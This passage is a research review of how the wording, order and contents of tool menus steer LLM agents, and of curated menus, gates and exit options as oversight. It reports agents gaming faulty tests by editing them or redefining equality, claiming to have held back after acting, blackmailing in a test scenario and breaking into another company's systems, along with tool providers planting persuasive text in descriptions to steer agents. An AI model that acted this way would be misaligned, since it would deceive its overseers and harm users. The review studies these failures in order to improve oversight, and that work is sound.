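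In data from Montero-Porras and colleagues, GPT-5.1 chose the default of 26 with a probability of at least 0.92 under every wording, and Llama 3.3 chose it with a probability of at most 0.01. These results don't clearly support their conclusion that wording matters more than which model is choosing. Defaults had less influence when the models could choose only 0, 15 or 30, so results from a long list of numbers may overstate how much a default would influence choices from a menu of four tools.

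### Are agents easier to steer than people?

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with 30 people on the same 50 pairs of products. The agents moved between two product pages in a simulated shop and put one item in the basket. On some trials, the researchers added a line below one product's title, labelling it, for example, a best seller or the top pick of the review site Wirecutter. These labels made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose the marked product. The largest effect on any model was 62 points, for GPT-4o.

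That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 62-point effect comes from pairs matched on rating and price, and the people saw only unmatched pairs. On the unmatched pairs, the largest effect was 37 points, for Claude Sonnet 4. Eight of the 17 models responded more strongly than people did, and the other nine responded less strongly. Like a tool's position, the added text has the most influence when the options are otherwise equal. Many models relied heavily on product ratings when these differed. OpenAI's o3, for example, chose the higher-rated product 78 points more often, and the added line moved its choices by only 8 points, compared with 48 points when ratings and prices were equal.

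The average also mixes wording with real differences between offers. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" had the second-largest effect of the ten lines, after the Wirecutter recommendation, and a shopper who responds to it gets a better deal. Other lines offered free shipping or ruled out returns. An agent can respond to any of these terms without violating choice invariance.

When one sentence in the prompt told six of the models that the user didn't trust experts, an expert recommendation had almost no influence. When the prompt said instead that the user valued experts highly, the models followed the recommendation almost every time. This suggests that part of the gap between agents and people comes from missing information. A person buying bananas knows what they like, whereas an agent that hasn't been told the user's preferences has to rely on what the page provides. Halimeh and colleagues also gave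 their agents no preferences between the products, and found them more responsive than the people in the shopping experiment they had adapted.

A game with a known best answer avoids this difficulty. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) adapts one from earlier research on people. The player chooses one of several baskets, which hold different numbers of each prize, and is told how many points each type of prize is worth. The prize counts are hidden, and the player loses 2 points for each one revealed. In half the games, the program offers the basket with the most prizes as a default. This basket is usually good but not always the best, because some prizes are worth more than others.

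People chose the default basket 88% of the time when the program offered it and 51% of the time when it didn't. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it every time it was offered, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human rate. Always accepting the default did no harm on average, as those three models earned 179.5 points, compared with 174.9 for people and a theoretical best of 183.6 for the game.

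In another version, the program suggested a random basket at the start and revealed its largest number for free. People took the suggestion 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o and people both earned about 171 points. With an early suggestion, people earned 172 and no model earned more than 159. Readily following suggestions raised scores when the suggestion contained good information and lowered them when it contained little. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, which reports on a later version of the study, points out that a total score can hide this.

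In the basket game, asking the models to reason step by step or showing them examples of human play didn't remove the effect. Those models are now old, though, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's results in the grocery shop show that reasoning can overcome a default in at least one newer model.

### When a label deserves weight

The weight a label deserves depends on how much more often it appears on good options than on bad ones. Suppose two tools are equally likely to be the better one, and a registry puts a "recommended" badge on one of them. If the badge goes to the better tool four times out of five, an agent that knows this should put the probability that the badged tool is better at 0.8. If providers can freely award themselves the badge, good and bad tools will carry it equally often, and the probability should stay at 0.5.

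Wang ran the main trials at a temperature of zero, where a weak preference between equivalent tools can produce a large change in selection share. A large change therefore doesn't show that an agent strongly trusts a label. A more informative test is whether the label outweighs something that matters to the task. Praise didn't outweigh the wrong region or language, but with nano it often outweighed a 5 MB file limit.

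The source of the text matters as much as its content. If the calendar agent's own developer writes that the agent should prefer `update_event` to `delete_event`, the agent should normally comply. An outside provider's statement that its deletion tool "should be called whenever possible" is advertising. If both sentences appear in the same description field, the agent may be unable to tell who wrote which. A registry could help by separating providers' claims from facts it has checked. "Actively maintained" would then be a good reason to choose a tool if the registry had confirmed it.

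A default may also influence agents partly through what they infer about it. Halimeh and colleagues' prompt didn't explain why the shop had preselected certain products, so telling agents that the selection was random would show how much of the effect is due to framing.

Providers have good reason to exploit these preferences. In a simple model that Wang fitted to the results, each of two competing providers gains by adding praise, whatever the other does. Once both have added it, their shares are equal again and each has paid for the text. The praise no longer helps the agent choose, because every tool has it. Providers can also tune names and descriptions to attract calls, and the agent's choice then depends more on their effort than on the quality of their tools.

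Sellers may already be writing for agents, intentionally or not. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied more than six million product listings on Etsy. They asked GPT-5-mini to select or pass over products, then measured how much better a second model could predict those decisions when it had the listing text. After ChatGPT's release, the text became 0.143 bits more informative about those decisions, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A separate study with people found little or no change in how useful the text was to them.

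Listings became better at separating the products the model would select from those it would reject, but this doesn't mean that agents now choose the average product more often. The data are observational, and sellers may simply have copied successful listings. The trend still matters for testing agents, because a test based on old descriptions may not predict an agent's choices once providers have adapted their text to that agent.

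## Choosing among plans and skills

Providers write tool descriptions before a request arrives, whereas an agent that chooses among plans often writes the options itself. Asked to "Clear my Friday afternoon", the calendar agent might draft three plans:

- Find the events, delete them all and confirm.
- Find the events, move the job interview to Monday and delete the rest.
- Find the events, ask the user about the interview and act on the answer.

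Plans are longer than tool descriptions, and they overlap. All three start with the same search, and the first two delete most of the same events, so it's unclear how many distinct options the menu has. The agent also has to judge each plan before seeing how it turns out, which *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes is a difficulty for any method that compares unfinished attempts. An early choice also affects every later menu, because an agent that has deleted the interview can no longer move it.

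### Where the candidates come from

In many agents, a model generates several candidates, the program puts them in one prompt, and the same model or another one picks. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, did this at every turn of long tasks in a computer terminal. One model sampled four or eight candidate commands, and a stronger model, the selector, returned the number of the one it judged best. Only that command ran. *MindFlow* (2025) describes a customer-support agent that chooses among whole plans, which can be a chain of tool calls, a single call or a direct reply. Replying without calling a tool is therefore on the same list as the other options.

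The selector can choose only from the plans the generator drafts, so the number of drafts affects the choice. If each draft independently has a 9% chance of being a plan to ask the user, the chance of getting at least one such plan is 31% with four drafts and 53% with eight.

Sampling also produces near-copies. If six of eight drafts delete everything, a selector that picked at random would delete everything three quarters of the time. The number of near-copies shows how likely the generator is to propose deletion, whereas copies that a developer adds to a tool menu carry no such information. Majority voting relies on this information, and it fails when the most common answer is wrong. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, put up to 29 attempts at a visual puzzle in one prompt and had a model compare their reasoning. This solved seven more test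 items than majority voting did.

In some designs, the candidates influence one another as the model generates them. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for exactly three short action sequences in one response. A second prompt asks for a score from 0 to 10 for each. The model writes each sequence and each score with the earlier ones in its context, so order can matter in both stages.

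### Lists, pairs and single candidates

*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of showing candidate commands to a selector. A small model, TMAX-9B, proposed eight commands at each step. It also selected among them, except in the last row of the table.

| What the selector sees | Selector calls per step | Selector tokens per run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
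| Nothing (one command, no selection) | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| All eight in one list | 1 | 600 | 51.0% |
| One candidate at a time | 8 | 7,000 | Slightly over 51.0% |
| Two at a time | Up to 28 | 125,700 | 54.8% |
| Two at a time, after training on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons | Up to 28 | Not given here | 57.1% |
| All eight in one list, with GPT-5.6 Sol selecting | 1 | Not given here | 68.0% |

The selector's ability mattered more than the format. Scoring one candidate at a time keeps order and the other candidates from affecting the score, but it helped little, probably because the model could no longer compare candidates. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a compromise in which a teacher model compares several actions but explains each on its own merits, and a smaller model trained on those explanations sees one action at a time.

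With eight candidates, Bhandari and colleagues' method raised success from 47.5% to 55.2% for one generator and from 73.3% to 76.7% for another. They acknowledge that a selector's choice may depend on the whole list, but these success rates don't show how often a different order would have changed the chosen command. The selectors preferred longer commands, which often chained several operations together. This preference may have been sensible, since the agents needed roughly half as many turns, but model judges also tend to favour length where it is less clearly useful.

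### Swapping two candidates

In a swap test, a judge compares the same two candidates in both orders. If it picks the same position both times, its verdict depends on position. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran this test with four model judges and summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, but only 57% after the researchers made the summaries nearly equal in length.

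They ran the swap test on these summaries of similar length and required each judge to pick a winner. Between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. A judge choosing at random would flip on half the pairs, but these judges generally favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders 52 times as often as it chose whichever came second in both. Moving the article to the end reversed the preferred position for three of the four judges.

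The summary pairs whose verdicts flipped were barely more similar than the others, so a developer couldn't have identified them by comparing the texts. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better, much as agents do with equivalent tools. Letting the judge answer "equal" and having it reflect on each criterion separately reduced disagreement between its verdicts in the two orders by 44% to 65%.

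Other tests give similar results. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns responses that contain advertising, swapping the order of the responses changed 31% of verdicts on average across eight judges, and 24% for the most stable one. *BayesJudge* (2026) found large differences between judges comparing two summaries. When Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict clearly followed position, it favoured the second summary 99.9% of the time, compared with 64% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also had far fewer such verdicts.

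All these judges compared texts, and no published swap test seems to cover plans that an agent has yet to carry out. The closest is in Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues' *AgentLens* (2026), where a model compares complete records of two coding sessions. The test averages the scores from the two orders, which gives zero if order has no effect. Across ten comparisons, the average was never more than 0.04 from zero, while Opus 4.7 led the weaker Haiku 4.5 by 0.37 to 0.51.

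This suggests that order matters little when the judge has detailed evidence, but the result is an average over many tasks, so flips in opposite directions could cancel out. The judge also had a review of each session, written without reference to the other session. An agent choosing between two fresh drafts usually has neither a review nor a record of what happened.

### Verdicts that depend on the other candidates

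Putting several plans in one prompt can also change how the model judges each one. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured this effect for texts. Models graded 2,000 items per task in batches of 25, and then the same items were put into new random batches. Each item was supposed to be judged on its own, so the rest of the batch should have made no difference.

For five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, moving an item to a new batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and short student answers. For four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, it changed 6% to 15%. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instructions had much smaller effects. One model graded a correct student answer as "correct" on its own, "partial" in two batches and "correct" in a third, with high confidence each time. On an easier task, judging whether a review was positive, 2.9%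 to 3.9% of decisions changed.

Small changes in a score can flip many decisions when the scores are close to the threshold. Xie and Alanwar model this by assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. If the threshold is at the median and the batch accounts for a share D of the variation in scores, then

flip rate = arccos(1 − D) / π

A share of 1% flips 4.5% of decisions, and a share of 10% flips 14.4%.

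Most of the variation between batches came from the item's position and the order of the other items. Another 11% to 22% came from which items shared the batch, and shuffling within a batch can't remove that part. Even after a majority vote over nine orders of each batch, 52% to 60% of the flips remained. In separate tests, changing only the other items' texts or only the model's earlier verdicts also altered decisions, so a model that scores three plans in turn could be affected by the text of the other plans and by its own earlier scores.

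Unlike these items, plans are alternatives to one another, so comparing them can be useful. Seeing the second calendar plan might help the model notice that the first one deletes a job interview. To test whether the other plans influence a score for a bad reason, a developer could add an irrelevant plan, such as booking a flight, and check whether the scores of the original three change.

### Skills that keep mentioning an action

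Agents also choose actions with the help of *skills*, written procedures that a program retrieves for the task. A skill may mention an action many times, even though the action suits only one stage of the procedure. *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether repetition alone makes an agent more likely to choose the action.

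They took 185 decision points from successful runs of ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents do tasks such as heating food. At each point they picked a competing action that was possible and relevant to the task but differed from the one in the successful run. They then varied how often the skills mentioned the object involved, such as a microwave, from zero to eight times. They kept the total word count and the agent's situation the same, and let the model write any next action.

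Each extra mention made models choose the competing action about 0.9 percentage points more often, or roughly 7 points for eight mentions. When the researchers supplied the same skills as images, eight mentions added only about 2 points. The models could still detect the repetition in the images, but it influenced their actions less.

The competing action wasn't always a mistake, so Yang and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-9B continue from each decision point, once after each of the two actions. With eight mentions in text, the agent finished 26% of tasks after the competing action and 34% after the original one. The gap was 10 points with four mentions and 2 with none, and only the four-mention gap was clearly distinguishable from chance. When both runs succeeded, the one with the competing action took about two more steps.

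If an agent chose an action 7 percentage points more often, and that action lowered success by 8 points, success would fall by about half a percentage point per decision. This loss is small compared with the benefit of having skills, which raised the same model's success in ALFWorld from 16% to 66%. A developer should still check whether a skill repeats an action that would be harmful at the wrong moment.

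### Whether feedback corrects a poor first choice

A poor first choice matters less if the agent notices that it isn't working. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning. The agent handles scheduling requests over 90 turns. It has three groups of five equivalent tools, and each group is described by its own skill. Only one group works at a time, and the others return a bare failure message. The working group can change after turns 15, 40 and 65, but the menu stays the same.

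The table shows how often agents completed the request in the 25 turns after the second change.

| Model | Change to a group that had worked before | Change to a group that had never worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74% | 39% |

Clear failure messages didn't reliably correct the weaker models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite called no working tool on 57% of turns after the change to the new group. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to pick one group early in a run and stick with it, so its results depended heavily on which group it picked. GPT-5.5 did better mainly because it called several groups at once, which kept the working group in use but wasted calls.

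Telling the models to reuse the last tool that worked and switch groups after a failure helped the two stronger ones. Ye scores each run by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but barely changed the other two models' scores.

The descriptions of the groups also affected how widely agents searched. In tests with other tools, Ye described the groups either as rival providers or as complementary parts of one service. Agents called fewer groups per turn when the groups were described as rivals in 53 of 64 matched pairs. For cloud storage, GPT-5.5 called all five groups when they were described as complementary, but only about one when they were described as rivals. Concentrating on one group helped only when that group worked.

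Feedback on a plan is often less clear than this. If the calendar agent deletes the job interview, the tool returns a success message, and the agent has no reason to reconsider until the user complains.

### Small shifts over many steps

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and the agent chooses a suitable action at each step with probability 0.98. If the steps are independent and the agent can't repair a mistake, it gets through the whole task with probability

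0.98^20 = 0.67

If a change to the menu lowers the probability at each step from 0.98 to 0.97, the overall probability for the 20-step task falls by about 12 percentage points, to 0.97^20, or 0.54. The shift may instead be concentrated in a few steps, since menus have the most influence on close decisions. A fall from 0.98 to 0.93 at four of the 20 steps would also lower the overall probability to 0.54.

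The calculation assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more or less likely. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) gives evidence against this from 22 models that attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times each. Lee calls a tool call off-path if most successful runs of that task didn't use the tool. An off-path call raised the probability of another on the next call by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. Some of this increase may come from agents calling the same unusual tool twice in a row.

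This kind of dependence concentrates mistakes in fewer runs. If mistakes in the example followed the same pattern but still occurred on 2% of steps overall, 73% of runs would have none, compared with 67% if mistakes were independent. At 3%, 62% of runs would have none, compared with 54%. The menu change would reduce the share of mistake-free runs by 11 percentage points instead of 12, but the runs that went wrong would contain more mistakes.

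Many mistakes can also be repaired, so the example probably overstates the loss on ordinary tasks. Lee compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task and found no clear difference in how closely they kept to the usual tools during the first half. Runs that began with a less common tool did no worse than the others. Failure in these tasks usually followed gradual drift rather than one bad opening choice, which leaves time to intervene unless the agent takes an irreversible action, such as deleting the interview.

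## Curated menus as a means of oversight

Before a calendar agent deletes an interview, an overseer can remove `delete_event` from the menu, hide it until the user agrees, or add an option for the agent to ask or stop. Removing a tool limits what the agent can do, but the agent can ignore an added option. How often it chooses that option depends on the model, the instructions and the rest of the menu.

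### Four ways to curate a menu

- An *allowlist* names the tools an agent may call, and the program rejects every other call.
- A *gated tool* stays off the menu until some condition holds, such as the user's consent to a deletion.
- A *fixed set of approved actions* replaces a general tool with specific choices. Instead of `update_event`, the agent might get "move the interview to Monday at 10" and "leave the interview where it is".
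- *Exit options* let the agent ask a question, report a problem, refuse or stop.

A program can combine these designs. Suresh Babu and Iyer describe a filter that hides high-impact tools until the user has authorised them, and a recovery menu that appears after a tool fails, with options such as retrying, asking the user, escalating or aborting. They tested neither, though their causal minimal filter exposed agents to fewer risky tools than the full menu did.

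Exit options often come with conditions. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 had a tool for ending conversations by July 2025. Its instructions told the model to use the tool only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user, and never when someone might be at risk of self-harm. The model had to apply these conditions itself, whereas a gate would have enforced them in code by removing the tool whenever they were not met.

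### What removing a tool prevents

If the program runs only the tools on the menu, an agent can't call any others, but it may still get the same result with the tools it has. Without `delete_event`, the calendar agent could still clear Friday afternoon by using `update_event` to move the interview to next year.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this kind of substitution in coding agents. The tests for each task were altered to contradict the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered performance on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and restored that performance. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Other models could still write code that recognised the test inputs, or redefine the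 equality operator so that every comparison returned true.

Agents don't always look for a substitute when the menu lacks a tool they need. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should complete one version and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. Across 17 models, agents handled both versions correctly in 46% of pairs on average. They did best, at 67%, on pairs where the second version lacked a necessary tool. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the ordinary version of one of these pairs, they always correctly declined the other. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 did so less than half the time.

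A tool left off the menu may be a safety check. In one case, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that the tool for verifying a payment was missing but still made an unauthorised $500 transfer. An overseer who drops a verification tool to shorten the menu should also drop the action that depends on it.

Gates can also control the order of actions. Seven models in *AgentAbstain* cancelled a flight before noticing that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A menu that withheld the cancellation tool until the agent had found a replacement flight would have prevented this, although the benchmark didn't test gates.

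### When there is no safe way to do the task

Removing the safe way to do a task may make an agent more dangerous if a risky way remains. The closest evidence comes from *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), which took records of agents using tools, cut each record off at a risky decision and asked 20 models for the next step. A scenario has a safe path if at least one action does what the user asked and also avoids the risk in question.

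For example, the calendar agent can clear Friday safely if it has an `archive_event` tool that lets the user restore events. If it can only delete events permanently, it may have to propose something else or ask the user.

The table gives the share of unsafe actions in the two kinds of scenario.

| Models | Safe path | No safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| General open-weight | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

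All 20 models behaved worse without a safe path, including on 408 closely matched pairs. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because an agent that simply does what the user asks can be safe only when a safe path exists. With or without a safe path, the agents could act safely by asking, refusing or suggesting an alternative. When there was no safe path, frontier models suggested an alternative 27% to 31% of the time, while the open-weight models more often carried out the request.

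We can't tell from these results how much adding one safe tool would help, because the researchers changed the users' requests and the surroundings but kept the tools as similar as they could. The results do suggest that removing `archive_event` while leaving `delete_event` on the menu is risky, since safety then depends on whether the agent is willing to leave the request unfulfilled.

The chance for human review also mattered. When Shang and colleagues took 86 cases in which a model had acted safely and removed the chance for anyone to review the action before it took effect, the model acted unsafely in 45 of them. Increasing the number of people or things affected changed the result in only 14 of 78 safe cases, so random variation probably doesn't explain most of the 45. In one scenario, models that had held back customers' personal data shared it once the user had approved sharing in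 advance and become unavailable. An `ask_user` tool may therefore do little good if the agent knows that nobody will answer.

### Giving the agent a way out

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested a quit option on 12 models (one counted twice, with and without its thinking mode) in 144 simulated tasks, such as making payments and controlling door locks. The instructions left out information that the agent needed to act safely. One prompt didn't mention quitting, a second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and a third also required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Another model rated the agents' safety from 0 to 3.

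| Model | Safety, quitting not mentioned | Safety, quitting allowed | Safety, told when to quit | Quit rate, allowed → told when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 34% → 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 30% → 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 6% → 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 1% → 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 1% → 0% |

Averaged across the models, safety rose by 0.17 when the prompt allowed quitting and by 0.40 when it also specified when to quit. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the difference to a "compulsion to act" that the option alone doesn't overcome. But the prompt that specified when to quit also told agents to be careful, and no prompt gave that advice without mentioning quitting, so we can't tell how much the option itself contributed.

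Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. It would probably fall more on ordinary work, because stopping was often the right choice in the tasks tested. Claude 4 Sonnet could quit 72% of them with almost no loss of helpfulness because it started at only about 1 out of 3.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested the option to report a problem separately from the instruction not to cheat. Eight models worked on nine programming problems whose automatic tests were faulty. Some agents had a tool for reporting such faults to an independent authority, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both. An agent counted as cheating if it hardcoded an answer or altered the test files. Each cell below covers 360 runs.

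| | No policy | Written policy |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting tool | 23.6% cheated | 9.7% cheated |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% cheated | 5.3% cheated |

The reporting tool roughly halved the odds of cheating, and the policy cut them to about a quarter. Together they cut the odds to about a ninth, close to the product of the two separate effects, so the tool still helped when the agent already knew the rules. Agents with both solved about as many problems as agents with neither (52.5% and 50.6%).

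Six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely when they had both the tool and the policy. The other two were Gemini models, and Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more than usual when it had only one of the two. Gomez also left out six models that rarely cheated in a first round, so the average covers only models with a clear cheating problem.

Two other experiments found large effects. In an earlier study by Gomez, giving ten models a reporting channel cut their rate of harmful actions from 38.7% to 1.2% in a scenario that tempted them to blackmail. Zhong and colleagues told coding agents to flag faulty tasks for a person, and flagging a task ended the run. With this instruction, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

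The lack of an exit has also mattered outside planned experiments. Gomez recounts that OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test were given tasks that were impossible as configured, looked for workarounds and broke into another AI company's production systems. In its review, OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident.

### Whether the surrounding software lets an agent stop

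An agent usually runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in three harnesses on ordinary tasks, using 263 risky skills from public marketplaces. Agents almost never both warned the user and abandoned the task in Codex or Gemini CLI, but in Claude Code they did so in 38.4% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21.7% with Claude Opus 4.6. The paper concludes that limits in the harness determine whether an agent can explicitly end a risky task.

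The results for models that ran in two harnesses point to a smaller role for the software.

| Model | Warned and stopped in Codex | Warned and stopped in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.5% | 6.1% |

The Claude models ran only in Claude Code, so their high rates could come from the models, the harness or both. Agents didn't need to stop to be safe, because each task had a safe way to finish. GPT-5.4 in Codex never warned and stopped, but in 74% of runs it warned the user and completed the task safely. It took a risky action in 19% of runs, compared with 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

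### How a menu can mislead its author

An overseer may take a choice as evidence of the agent's judgement even when the menu determined much of the result. Experiments support some of the ways this can happen, while others are inferred from related work.

| Feature of the menu | Possible mistake | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One safe option beside many versions of a risky one | Treating a crowded menu's effect as a preference for risk | Measured in models that score a list in one pass; inferred for agents that reason |
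| A stop option that always comes last | Treating a position effect as unwillingness to stop | Measured for tools and for a question about leaving a chat; inferred for an agent's stop tool |
| No way to refuse | Treating a forced answer as willingness | Measured on exam questions; inferred for tool menus |
| Approval of a choice that the menu largely determined | Treating the author's decision as the agent's independent agreement | Inferred |

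Duplicating a risky option can reduce the safe option's share of choices, as it did in typed decision models. Duplicating the safe option is just as misleading, because a test that offers five ways to ask the user and one way to delete events may make an agent look more cautious than it is.

The evidence on stop options comes from chats rather than tasks with tools. Ensign and colleagues let models leave a conversation by calling a tool, writing a set phrase or answering a question that appeared after each reply. In continuations of real conversations, models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method. Some models strongly favoured whichever answer came first or last, so the researchers asked the question with the answers in both orders.

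The method also affected which conversations the models left, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. Some apparent exits were misunderstandings. For example, when a user had been asking for translations, a model might treat the question about leaving as another text to translate. Such mistakes made up about 22% of the cases in which Qwen2.5-7B seemed to prefer to leave.

Forced choices can hide refusals almost completely. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked two small models about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The models refused a substantial share of the questions when they could answer freely. When told to reply with the letter of one of four options, they almost never refused, even on questions they had refused in most of their free answers. They were about as accurate on those questions as on the ones they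 had never refused.

The instruction to reply with a letter caused most of the change, wherever it appeared in the prompt. The researchers disabled ten of the attention components that make Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer with a letter. This lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised that of a word that typically begins a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05, so the components explain part of the effect in that model. A menu of tools might have a similar effect if the program requires a tool call at every step, but the experiment involved no tools.

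Including a safe answer doesn't fully solve the problem. *ManagerBench* (2025) asks models to choose between two courses of action, one of which is always safe, and counts a failure to choose as an error on the grounds that inaction doesn't resolve the conflict. Most models answered more than 95% of the time, but one version of Gemini with limited thinking gave no valid answer in 44.5% of cases. The rule makes sense if someone must decide immediately, but if the real agent could ask its manager, the score leaves out a response that might be better than either option.

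Approval is a weak check when a filter has already removed the alternatives. If the filter that showed an average of 0.99 tools per step in office tasks offers only `delete_event`, the agent's call adds little independent judgment about whether to delete. A person's approval is similarly limited when they approve one of three plans without knowing what the program left out. A record of the removed options would let a reviewer see how much the menu had narrowed the choice.

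### Choosing safely and failing to act

An agent can also avoid harm because it doesn't manage to do anything. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, built a test called PhoneSafety from 700 risky moments in real phone use, such as a payment page that appears when the user has only asked to download a song. They sorted each agent's next action into a safe choice, an unsafe choice or a failure to do either. They also calculated

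conditional safety = safe choices / (safe choices + unsafe choices)

The table shows four of the eight models they tested.

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Neither | Conditional safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM was harmless 90.5% of the time, only slightly less often than Claude Opus 4.6, but it made a third as many safe choices. It might do more harm if it became better at operating a phone. Across the eight models, general skill with phones correlated strongly with the ability to take a relevant action (0.91) but only weakly with conditional safety (0.24).

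In a separate check, Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots. Unsafe choices fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but failures rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, so safe choices must have fallen from about 52% to 19%. Someone who counted only unsafe choices would have concluded that the agents were safer without screenshots.

A confusing menu could produce the same false improvement. If an overseer puts the calendar tools behind a complicated approval procedure and deletions fall by half, the agent may have become more careful, or it may be failing to complete the procedure. The instructions that accompany a menu can affect failures too. Changing the written rules for when an agent could act without asking raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate on the phone test from 30.0% to 46.5%.

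The boundary between a safe choice and a failure isn't always clear. Tang and colleagues counted some requests for the user's help as failures when the expected safe action was something else. Treating all of these requests as safe raised a model's share of safe choices by up to 4.8 percentage points without changing the ranking. Before the runs begin, designers of a menu test should therefore specify every acceptable way to stop or ask for help.

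An agent's final message isn't enough to tell whether it showed real caution, so overseers also need records of its tool calls. In *AgentAbstain*, agents that should have declined did so openly in 59.9% of runs, stopped without explaining why in 17.8% and carried on in 19.7%. In the other 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have held back. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the simulated account's low balance prevented the payment.

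### Who gets to steer

The case for steering by menu is that it works immediately and needs no retraining. Gomez argues that restrictions such as sandboxes have to keep up with an agent's growing skill at getting around them, whereas a reporting tool makes use of that skill, because an agent that can exploit a faulty test can also describe the fault. Her results support this for most of the models she tested, with no measurable drop in the number of problems solved.

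The argument against relying on curated menus for oversight is that the same agents also respond to text written by other people. In *OpenSkillRisk*, agents instructed to put the user's goals above those of a skill still took risky actions in 17% to 53% of runs, depending on the model and harness. A tool provider can add a persuasive sentence to a tool description that appears on the same menu as the overseer's stop option. Someone else may therefore be able to make an agent reckless with the same kind of wording that made it cautious.

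These two views conflict less if the agent is responding to its real options. An agent with perfect choice invariance would ignore an outsider's rewording of the menu but would still use a new reporting tool when it had something to report, because the tool lets it do something it couldn't do before. The agent may also reasonably infer from the new tool that faults are likely, as in Sen's argument that a menu can be evidence.

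However, some of the benefit in these experiments probably came from presentation. Agents in the quitting study could already end a task by saying that they couldn't continue safely, which had the same effect as quitting. The average gain of 0.17 from mentioning the option therefore came from making an existing choice more noticeable. Agents in the coding study could likewise mention a faulty test in their final answer, though they couldn't send a report to an independent authority.

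Agents trained to ignore how a menu is presented might use an exit whenever they should, even if the prompt doesn't draw attention to it, or they might go back to ignoring the exit. Testing the same agents on their use of exits and their response to reordered or reworded menus would help show which is more likely, but none of these studies did both. Until someone does, overseers have good reason to restrict who can edit the menu and to enforce the most important limits in code, where they hold even if an outsider's text persuades the agent to try something harmful.

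### Rules for overseers

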